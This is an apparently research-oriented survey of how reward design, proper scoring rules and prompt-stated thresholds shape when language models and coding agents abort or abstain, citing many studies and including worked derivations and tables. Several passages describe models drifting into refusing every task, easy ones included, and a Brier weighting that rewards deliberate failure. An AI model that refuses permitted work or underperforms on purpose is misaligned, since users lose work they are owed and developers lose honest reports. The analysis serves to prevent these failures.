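Suppose the agent reports an estimate q, and the developer then draws an abort price evenly from 0 to 1. If the price is above q, the agent aborts and receives the price. Otherwise it attempts the task and receives 1 for success or 0 for failure. The price falls below q with probability q, so attempts contribute q × p. Aborts contribute the average of all prices above q, weighted by how often they occur, which is (1 − q²)/2. The expected payoff is

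q × p + (1 − q²)/2.

The payoff's slope with respect to the reported probability q is p − q, where p is the true solve probability, so the payoff is highest when q = p. An agent that reports too high a probability will attempt the task in some cases where the abort reward is worth more than the attempt, and one that reports too low a probability will abort in some cases where the attempt is worth more. Either error lowers the payoff by (q − p)²/2. For a task with p = 0.4, reporting 0.4 gives a payoff of 0.58 and reporting 0.7 gives 0.535.

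The developer doesn't have to draw the prices. It is enough to run every attempt, observe the result y (1 or 0), and pay the average over all possible prices:

q × y + (1 − q²)/2.

Because y² = y, this equals

½ × y − ½ × (q − y)² + ½.

The first term is half an ordinary reward for correctness, and the second subtracts half the Brier score for that attempt. The constant ½ doesn't affect any choice.

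A scoring rule is proper if no other report scores better on average than the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. It suits an abort action because, as the derivation shows, a lower Brier score means that the agent would make better abort decisions on average if the abort reward could be anything between 0 and 1. A developer who expects abort rewards only around 0.5 could draw more of them from that range, which makes errors there count more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that reporting the true probability is still the only best policy under any weighting that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, provided that the total reward stays finite.

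### Training on accuracy and honesty together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models on this reward, without the halves and the constant, and called the method RLCR. The model answers a question, states its confidence q and receives

y − (q − y)².

Damani and colleagues proved that, for any given answer, the model earns the most reward by honestly reporting its chance of being right. They also proved that, when its reports are honest, it earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. With an honest report, an attempt with success probability p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose.

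On Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR and ordinary correctness training reached similar accuracy on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs (62.1% and 63.0%, respectively). On those questions, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for ordinary training. On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On kinds of question that the model had not trained on, ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary training.

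The results on the paragraph questions may overstate how well the method works, because the experimenters had removed relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of those questions, and a model can learn to notice that something is missing. A separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did almost as well on those questions, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but it did worse on new kinds of question.

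A developer who adds an abort action to this reward has to set the abort reward below the desired threshold. If aborting earns r and has no Brier term, the agent attempts a task only when p² > r, so the threshold is the square root of r. An abort reward of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.71. To get a threshold of 0.5, the developer needs an abort reward of 0.25.

The weight on the Brier term matters as well. Suppose the reward is y − k × (q − y)². The agent can always earn 0 by failing deliberately and reporting no confidence. An honest attempt earns p − k × p(1 − p), which is above 0 only when

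p > 1 − 1/k.

When k is 1 or less, the agent always does better to try than to fail deliberately. When k is 2, it does better to fail deliberately on every task with p below 0.5. The developer has in effect added an abort action with a threshold of 0.5, except that the agent submits a bad answer instead of handing the task over.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions* tested this with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. At k = 1, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. On a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs, raising k to 2 cut accuracy from 20% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. On one mathematics set, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level, while on another it hardly changed. Training on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness, brought accuracy close to zero on all four datasets.

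In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the same reward as RLCR by starting with a reward for abstaining and averaging it over every possible threshold. They had first tried drawing a threshold for each problem, stating it in the prompt and setting the reward to match. The resulting model refused about equally often at every threshold, even at 0, where it should never have refused.

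The averaged reward worked much better. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition-style problems. Using the averaged reward instead of ordinary correctness training raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.90 and lowered smoothed ECE from 0.56 to 0.18. Accuracy was 40% with the averaged reward and 36% with correctness training.

On obscure factual questions, which the training had not covered, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70 after, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues call this a transferable skill, and the ranking did partly carry over. But the model answered only 6% of these questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means it still greatly overstated its chances. A developer who moved such a model to a new kind of task would have to recalibrate its estimates before using them with an abort reward.

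This kind of training has a practical advantage over rewarding aborts directly, because the agent attempts every task and every estimate can be compared with a result. Confidence reports have therefore also been proposed as a fix for models that learn to abort every task.

For agents, the estimate has to cover a whole run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model estimate its chance of success at every step of a run, then scored each estimate against the run's outcome. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success.

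Hathidara also separated what the agent knows about tasks from what it knows about individual runs. From the first step, the trained agent could recognize many of the tasks it would fail, but it had much more trouble telling a good run from a bad one at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same difficulty in outside monitors. Even the pooled scores should be read with care, because in a separate experiment on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output ranked steps at least as well as the trained estimates in two of three environments.

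None of the three environments involved writing code. If the pattern holds for repairs, this training would help an agent choose which tasks to start, but the agent would still be poor at detecting whether a run already under way was going wrong.

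## Whether models follow an abort reward they are told about

A developer who wants to change an agent's threshold can retrain the agent with a different abort reward or state the new reward in the prompt. Stating it in the prompt takes much less work, but it only helps if the agent acts on the stated reward. In question-answering experiments, models often abstained more when the prompt offered abstention, but the size of the stated reward had much less effect, and almost none in small models.

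### Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed telling the model how a test scores errors. In their example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and the penalty for a mistake is 2 points. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that the penalty for a 75% threshold should be 3. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%.

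The 2026 version avoids this conversion by stating the abort reward directly. An abstention earns t, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so t is also the confidence threshold for answering. A model given this rule can guess freely when t is 0 and abstain more often as t rises.

To follow the rule, a model must be able to choose to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of success, and compare that estimate with t. A coding agent would need to meet the same requirements, with an abort action in place of "I don't know".

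Kalai and colleagues tested the rule with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as t rose. At t = 0.5, stating the rule also improved their scores. On a scale of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

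Some of this loss was avoidable. When the experimenters generated two answers and abstained if the model judged them inconsistent, scores improved at every threshold, and GPT-5's average at t = 0.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The inconsistency was evidence of a likely error that the model's own abstentions did not fully reflect.

### Naming the option matters more than the price

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon tested the three requirements separately. The main experiment used 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three stages of training in each of four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The models answered 500 factual questions without a scoring rule and with the rule at three values of t. Moon then repeated the experiment with one extra line in the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

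| Share of questions the model declined | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12 models, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4, with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

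The flat result with the line may be partly a ceiling effect, since abstention had little room to rise from 93%. But abstention also rose little in models with more room. Four models outside the main group of 12 abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the largest increase among them was 3.4 points. Phi-4, one of the four, moved by less than 3 points.

Other changes of wording also had large effects. At t = 0.75, the 12 models abstained on 10% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 35% under another. They abstained on 55% when given a sentence that allowed "I don't know" but set no threshold.

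Moon also looked for decisions that contradict each other. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 puts its chance of being right below 50%, so it should also decline at t = 0.9. Without the extra line, models broke this pattern at least once across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. These reversals show that the models did not compare one fixed estimate with each threshold. They don't prove that the models ignored the rule, because stating a threshold could change a model's estimate.

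With the line, reversals were rare, mostly because the models declined nearly everything. The final version of OLMo 3 put almost every question on the abstaining side even at t = 0.5. A very pessimistic model that followed the rule exactly would do this, but so would a model that ignored the number and reacted to the words "I abstain", and the abstention rate can't distinguish the two.

### Supplying the probability

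To test the comparison by itself, Moon showed each of the 12 models one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9. If it is 95%, the model gives the answer at both values of t.

Moon's score measures how much more the model's decision changes with t when it should than when it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores t scores 0. The average score was 0.037.

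The test may explain part of the failure. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt, so they weren't simply failing to compare two numbers. When Moon gave the models only the numbers, without the question or answer, the average rose to 0.18. OLMo 3 relied mainly on the supplied probability, so its low score is better evidence that it fails to apply the threshold.

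Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 passed this test, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions still barely changed with t when they had to judge their own answers. A coding agent may therefore choose correctly in a worked example with stated odds but ignore the abort reward on a real repair.

### Comparing the numbers outside the model

A developer can use a separate rule, instead of the model, to compare the success estimate with the threshold t. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "True" as the success estimate. Moon then recalibrated the estimates with isotonic regression, and a separate rule released an answer only if its estimate was above t.

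This rule released 46% of the answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Coverage must fall as t rises because the rule applies a higher cutoff to the same estimates. At t = 0.5, the rule scored 0.092 above a policy of always abstaining, compared with 0.025 for the models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. At 0.75 there was no clear difference. Recalibration was necessary because the raw estimates scored 0.65 at t = 0.75, below the 0.75 from always abstaining.

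The correction did not transfer reliably between datasets. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the rule released 29% of the answers and scored worse than always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of the released answers were right. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule abstained too often, but it still scored better than the models' own decisions at t = 0.5.

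For coding agents, the equivalent mistake would be to fit the correction on one codebase and use it on a harder one. The agent would still abort more often when the abort reward was higher, so its abort rates would not reveal the problem. The developer would have to check results on the new codebase. The number of tasks needed may be manageable. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a correction fitted to 100 labelled questions scored slightly below always abstaining, and one fitted to 200 scored slightly above.

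### Large penalties and almost no abstentions

The models in Moon's study are small, but larger models can also ignore a stated penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models then at or near the frontier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told each model to maximize its expected reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

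On grade-school mathematics, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model abstained on any of the 1,273 questions under any of the five prompt versions, though error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate gives an average of about −5 points per question, while abstaining on every question would have earned 0.

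The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the prompt changed from no penalty to a penalty of 100, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 2% to 11%.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit overconfidence, since a model that is more than 99% confident in every answer can apply the rule correctly and never abstain. The models' response on GPQA, where they were less accurate, is what one would expect if at least some of them were comparing a poor estimate of their chance of being correct with the threshold.

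One transcript shows the comparison failing. DeepSeek-V3 noticed that a problem was ambiguous, worked out that "I don't know" was the safest reply given a 5-point penalty, and wrote that reply in its reasoning, but then gave a wrong answer. Better calibration wouldn't have prevented this, though a single example can't show how common it is.

### Confidence drives abstention

The evidence is more favourable on whether models use their confidence at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. They first asked the questions without an option to abstain and measured confidence from the calibrated probability of the chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with abstention as a fifth choice.

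GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty or the other explanations tested. This prompt specified no threshold, but GPT-4o behaved roughly as if it had one at 77% confidence, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activations. They took the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifts in confidence and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into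 a decision.

Finally, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but not as the rule requires. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

The change around that point was also gradual. According to the fitted model, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increases GPT-4o's chance of abstaining on such a question from about 53% to about 80%, whereas exact compliance would increase it from 0% to 100%.

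Some of the extra caution may have been reasonable. The prompt described abstaining as asking an "oracle" model for advice and gave no penalty for asking. If the fallback is always right and carries no penalty, a model does best to use it whenever it has any doubt. A coding agent could make the same inference from a prompt that sets an abort reward of 0.3 but also mentions that an expert engineer is standing by.

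### Where the findings agree and conflict

A model's decision to abort can depend on its confidence but not on the abort reward it is told about. Suppose a coding agent attempts a repair only when its confidence is at least 0.77, whatever the prompt says. It would drop its least promising repairs, which looks sensible, but it would drop the same ones at abort rewards of 0.3 and 0.9. Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence affects which questions a model declines, while Moon's main result is about whether the stated reward changes the cutoff.

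The studies disagree on how much stated thresholds affect models. The thresholds had a clear effect in Kalai et al. and Kumaran et al., almost none in Moon, and an effect on only some questions in Mohamadi et al. Model size may explain part of this disagreement, although Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models also hardly responded.

The prompt probably explains more. GPT-4o never abstained on MedQA under a penalty of 100, but as Moon notes, it abstained on 47% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. Both the questions and the instructions differed. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to rate its chance of being right first and then compare that rating with the threshold, so their prompt spelled out how to apply the rule.

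Even that prompt didn't work for every model. Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when no threshold was given. The results therefore show what models can do with a favourable prompt, and developers may not get the same results with the first prompt they write.

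### Checking whether a coding agent follows the price

These four studies cover question answering, where a model usually makes one decision about one short answer. The coding experiments described earlier, such as ImpasseBench, gave agents an exit without stating a reward for it. Many agents used the exit, which resembles the effect of Moon's "I abstain" line, but these experiments did not test how agents respond to a stated reward.

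A high abort rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is following the abort reward. The developer has to run the same tasks at two or more stated rewards, with every other word of the prompt unchanged, and make two checks:

- Coverage should fall as the abort reward rises.
- The agent should not attempt a task at a high abort reward if it aborted that task at a lower one.

The table applies these checks to four imaginary agents on the evenly spread queue of 1,000 tasks. All four abort 600 tasks at an abort reward of 0.6.

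| Agent | Aborted at 0.3 | Aborted at 0.6 | Aborted at 0.3 but attempted at 0.6 | Success rate if forced to attempt the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the price | 300 | 600 | 0 | 30% |
| Has a fixed cutoff of 0.6 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 30% |
| Aborts at random, 60% of the time | 600 | 600 | 240 | 50% |
| Aborts at random, more often at higher prices | 300 | 600 | 120 | 50% |

The first check detects an agent whose cutoff stays fixed when the abort reward changes. The second detects an agent that aborts more often at higher rewards but chooses which tasks to abort at random. An agent that aborts everything always passes the second check, so passing means little unless coverage also falls as the reward rises. Forcing agents to attempt the tasks they aborted also tests their success estimates. The first agent should succeed on between 30% and 60% of the 300 tasks it aborts only at the higher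 reward.

An agent's decisions vary from run to run, so a few reversals, where it aborts a task at a lower abort reward but attempts it at a higher one, are normal. Running the queue twice at the same reward shows how many to expect from chance. If, when the reward goes up, the agent switches from aborting to attempting about as often as from attempting to aborting, the reward is having little effect.

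Aborts partway through a repair need more care, because two runs at the same task can uncover different evidence. An agent might abort at a reward of 0.3 after a discouraging test result, but finish the task at 0.6 in another run because it found the bug sooner. To remove this difference, the developer can copy one run at a chosen step, tell each copy a different abort reward, and ask it to continue or abort.

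## What training on an abort reward does to the threshold

Training a model on an abort reward changes its behaviour far more than stating the reward in a prompt, but the threshold doesn't always end up where the reward implies. Higher penalties for errors produced suitably cautious models in some experiments, but in others the models stopped answering questions they could still get right.

### A family of more and less cautious models

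Mohamadi and colleagues found that models mostly ignored stated penalties, then built the penalties into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), as shown earlier. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five values of λ, using the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Penalty, λ | Intended threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
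|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The models mostly abstained on problems they were likely to get wrong. The model trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained on 154 problems, and the model trained without a penalty got only 34% of those right, compared with 88% overall.

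Chow's tradeoff between errors and rejections gives a rough check on the thresholds. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 should make a model start abstaining on problems it solves between 83% and 91% of the time. The share of correct answers fell by 19.0 points and the share of wrong ones by 2.5, so about 88% of the extra abstentions gave up a correct answer, as the theory predicts. But between penalties of 1 and 2, the figure was about 90%, while the theory predicts 50% to 67%, so the penalties put the models in the right order but did not set each threshold precisely.

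Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut this to a few percent, and the models abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles at step 80 of training but 10% at step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

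That was a failure of training, because a better policy was possible. The model trained at a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 per puzzle when the experimenters scored it with a penalty of 20 per error, while the silent model earned 0. Declining almost every question was easier to justify on a set of medical exam questions. The model trained there with a penalty of 10 declined 99.6% of them, but its intended threshold was 91%, and no medical model in the experiment was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered.

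Even the selective puzzle models made some poor choices. The model trained at a penalty of 10 declined three of the puzzles about 70% to 80% of the time, although the unpenalized model solved them in 98% to 100% of attempts. It was right to always decline two other puzzles, which the unpenalized model solved 86% and 88% of the time, because both rates are below the 91% threshold.

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model on MATH with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separate models. If a model ignores the stated penalty, training it on random penalties is equivalent in expectation to training it on their average, 3.6. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly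 better than the one with penalties in its prompts.

### Passing aborted tasks down a chain

The separate models can also be combined in a cascade. The model trained with the highest penalty goes first, and when a model abstains, the problem goes to the one trained with the next lower penalty. On MATH, the full cascade solved 90.0% of problems with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. A single model trained without a penalty solved 88.5%, and a majority vote over 16 of its answers solved 91.1%.

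The first model declined 34% of the problems, and the later ones solved 79% of those, so its aborts were worth about 0.79 of a solved problem on average, minus the extra compute. The last model in the chain received the 4.6% of problems that every other model had declined and solved about a third of them. If a wrong answer does no extra damage, those problems should go to a human if the human's help is worth more than about a third of a solved problem.

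Asking the same model again after it abstains can also work. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% on its first try. When it could try again after each abstention, up to 64 tries in all, it solved 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Many of its abstentions must have come from an unlucky line of reasoning on a puzzle it could solve. So when a coding agent aborts partway through a run, it may be worth restarting it before calling an engineer.

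### How training can drift towards aborting everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* explains how a model can learn to abstain on everything even when a selective policy would earn more. The simplest case is an agent that attempts every task with the same probability P. Training adjusts P through a single number v, with P = 1/(1 + e^−v). For a task with solve probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to v is

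P × (1 − P) × (p − r).

Each task pushes v up if p is above r and down if p is below r. Because all tasks share v, only the average push matters. On the evenly spread queue with an abort reward of r = 0.6, the average of p − r is −0.1, so v falls and the agent attempts fewer tasks of every kind, including the ones it almost always solves.

If the agent starts by attempting every task, its mean reward rises from 0.5 toward 0.6 as it learns to abort them all. The best policy would earn 0.68, but a developer would see only a steadily rising reward curve.

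If each task had its own v, every task would end up on the correct side of the threshold. A neural network is somewhere in between, since it can tell tasks apart but shares parameters among them. The paper proves that the drift occurs in a class of models that judge tasks through a shared signal with a limited range. The drift requires that attempting everything earns less on average than aborting everything, that tasks share parameters, and that the abort is an action the model chooses during training. With an abort reward of 0.3, the evenly spread queue doesn't meet the first condition.

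Many training recipes include a safeguard that might be expected to prevent this. They subtract a penalty, β times a measure called the KL divergence, when the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. If v₀ is the starting value of v, the slope of this penalty is

β × P × (1 − P) × (v − v₀).

The pull back towards the original model contains the same factor P × (1 − P) as the reward's slope. When the agent attempts only one task in a thousand, this pull is about as weak as the push towards aborting.

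Suppose the agent starts by attempting 90% of tasks and β is 0.01. The reward and the divergence penalty balance when v has fallen by 10, at which point the agent attempts about one task in 2,400. The total penalty for never attempting anything is only 0.01 × ln(10), or 0.023, which is less than the 0.09 the agent gains in mean reward. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would work better, because that penalty grows without limit as attempts disappear. It would hold the attempt rate at about 9% here.

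In the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, which is a sharper choice than most agents face. The training mix combined questions the model usually got right with enough hard ones to make answering everything a losing policy. On 500 separate questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

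In repeat runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed by step 10. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, to a median answering probability of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. According to the theory, the few remaining answers gradually shift towards questions the model gets right, until answering again earns more reward on average than abstaining. Recovery time can grow exponentially, and the smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 steps. Few developers would keep paying for a run that had produced almost no answers for that long.

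### When the drift happens in other experiments

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table rescales their rewards so that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Without an option to abstain, Granite (2 billion parameters) got 47% of the questions right and Qwen3 (4 billion) got 68%.

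| Equivalent abort reward | Granite abstained | Qwen3 abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.375 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained much more often once the abort reward exceeded its average success rate. Qwen3's average success rate was above every abort reward in the table, and it kept answering. At an abort reward of 0.5, Granite was right on 71% of the questions it still answered, so abstaining on every question at a reward of 0.65 was probably too cautious. The 71% is imprecise because the test set had only about 100 questions.

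Reinforced Hesitation shows that an abort reward above the average success rate can cause collapse but doesn't always. On the puzzles, the unpenalized model was right 84% of the time, and penalties of 10 and 20 set thresholds above that. One of those runs nearly collapsed but recovered, while the other collapsed permanently. On the medical questions, where the average was 50%, models with intended thresholds of 67% and 83% still answered 21% and 7% of questions, and their accuracy on those was above the thresholds. Those models also reasoned about a question before deciding whether to answer, so they had more information than a model that must decide with its first token. A coding agent that can read the repository before aborting has a similar advantage.

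### How group normalization changes the abort reward

Group-normalized training methods, such as the widely used GRPO, subtract the group's mean reward from each run's reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. The division can erase the abort reward's effect on the threshold.

Take a group of eight runs at one task with an abort reward of 0.3, where seven runs abort and one attempts the repair.

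| Result of the attempt | Group mean | Attempt's reward minus the mean | Standard deviation | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.3875 | 0.6125 | 0.2315 | +2.65 |
| Failed | 0.2625 | −0.2625 | 0.0992 | −2.65 |

Before the division, a success counts for more than a failure, and the average score is zero at p = 0.3, as it should be. The division makes the two scores equal in size, which moves the zero point to p = 0.5.

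The result doesn't depend on the abort reward. If the attempt earns d more than an abort, its reward minus the mean is 7d/8, and the standard deviation is |d| × √7/8. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives √7 if d is positive and −√7 if it is negative. An abort reward of 0.8 would also give a threshold of 0.5.

This happens only when attempts are rare, fewer than about one per group. In larger samples with more attempts, the normalized scores push training in the intended direction. For tasks with solve probabilities between r and 0.5, the result can depend on where training starts. Suppose p is 0.4 and r is 0.3, so the agent should attempt the task. In groups of eight with one or two attempts, the average score still favours aborting, while in groups with three or more it favours attempting. The agent will therefore tend to stop attempting such a task if it seldom tries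 it at first, and to keep attempting it if it tries it often.

With an abort reward above 0.5, the error is reversed, and the agent keeps attempting some tasks it should abort. If r is 0.8, it should abort a task with p = 0.7, but normalization favours attempts once they become rare. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* shows that the attempt rate on such tasks settles at a level set by the group size, on the order of one run per group. The paper also tested normalization in runs that trained only a small decision-making component on top of a frozen language model. In those runs, once answers were rare, changing the penalty from 1 to 4 or 9 did not change how strongly normalization favoured answering.

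The simplest fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *SWE-Master* scores its repair attempts this way, and Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without the division. This restores the intended threshold but doesn't prevent the drift, since the collapses on Qwen2.5 also happened without the division.

Groups in which every run makes the same choice cause another problem. If all eight runs abort, every reward is r, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the agent learns nothing. At an attempt rate of one in a thousand, this happens in 99.2% of groups. Some methods discard such groups and sample new ones, but the paper proves that this doesn't change the expected push per run.

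If all eight runs attempt the task, every reward is 1 or 0 and r doesn't appear. The abort reward therefore affects training only through groups that contain both aborts and attempts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* names this as one difficulty in teaching a model to follow a stated threshold. The study trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompt, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. One version was trained with a reward that matched the threshold in the prompt, and another with a reward that always used a threshold of 0.75.

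Training made the model more cautious with both the matched and the fixed reward, but matching the reward to the prompt did not clearly help. The matched reward led to an average gain of 0.036 points per question over the fixed one, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084, and the fixed reward did better in one of the three training runs. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points with the matched reward and 2.2 with the fixed one. Together with the similar result from Reinforced Hesitation, this suggests that a developer should not rely on one trained model to follow whatever abort reward the prompt states.

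### Why TruthRL and TIAR didn't collapse

TruthRL, a 2025 training method that uses group normalization, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* reports that this kind of reward cut hallucinations by 19.1% without making the model refuse everything. *TIAR* starts from the same reward, and its model didn't end up refusing everything either. These results seem to count against the theory of drift.

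Both methods have an intended threshold of 0.5, which is where normalization would put it anyway, and this partly explains their success. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* also suggests that their training questions may have been easy enough to make answering everything worthwhile on average. That is plausible but unconfirmed, since many of *TIAR*'s 656 training questions were beyond the model's own knowledge. The short training of 20 steps isn't enough to explain the success, because Qwen2.5 collapsed within ten. The two successes show that a threshold of 0.5 can be safe on some question sets, but they don't test a threshold of 0.8.

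*TIAR*'s own contribution is to adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. After the usual normalization, it adds 1 − 2s to the score of each abstention, where s is the success rate of the attempts in that group. As noted earlier, this leaves the break-even point at 0.5, and that holds even when attempts are rare. With seven abstentions and one attempt, a success lowers each abstention's score by 1 and a failure raises it by 1, so the effects cancel on average when p = 0.5. The adjustment does widen the gap between the attempt's score and an abstention's, from 3.02 to 4.02.

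A larger margin could make learning faster, but the measured benefit was small. In a single training run, *TIAR* had better abstention scores than TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 datasets. A developer who wants a different threshold could instead add r − s, where r is the abort reward and s is the success rate, if a solved task earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. This adjustment is zero when r and s are equal. Neither version can make the agent return to a task it has stopped attempting, because a group without attempts has no success rate.

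### Aborted tasks get no practice

Chow's rule treats the solve probability as fixed, but training is meant to raise it. When an agent aborts a repair, the run contains no complete solution for training to reinforce, so the agent learns whether aborting was worthwhile but nothing about how to fix the bug.

Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of solving a certain kind of repair and the abort reward is 0.3. Aborting is currently the better choice, because an attempt earns 0.05 less on average. But suppose 100 practice attempts would raise the chance to 60%. The agent would lose 5 points of reward during practice, then earn 0.3 more per attempt than by aborting, so it would recover the loss within 17 tasks. An agent that follows its current threshold never makes those practice attempts, so an abort reward that suits its current solve probabilities can keep them from improving.

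Practice on other repairs may still help, and a model can keep an ability it has stopped using, as the silent Qwen2.5 models did. But a nearly silent model gets very little practice on any repair. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* includes a simulation in which enough practice would have raised the average success rate by 0.27 and made answering worthwhile again, but the rate had risen by only 0.005 by the time the collapse was complete.

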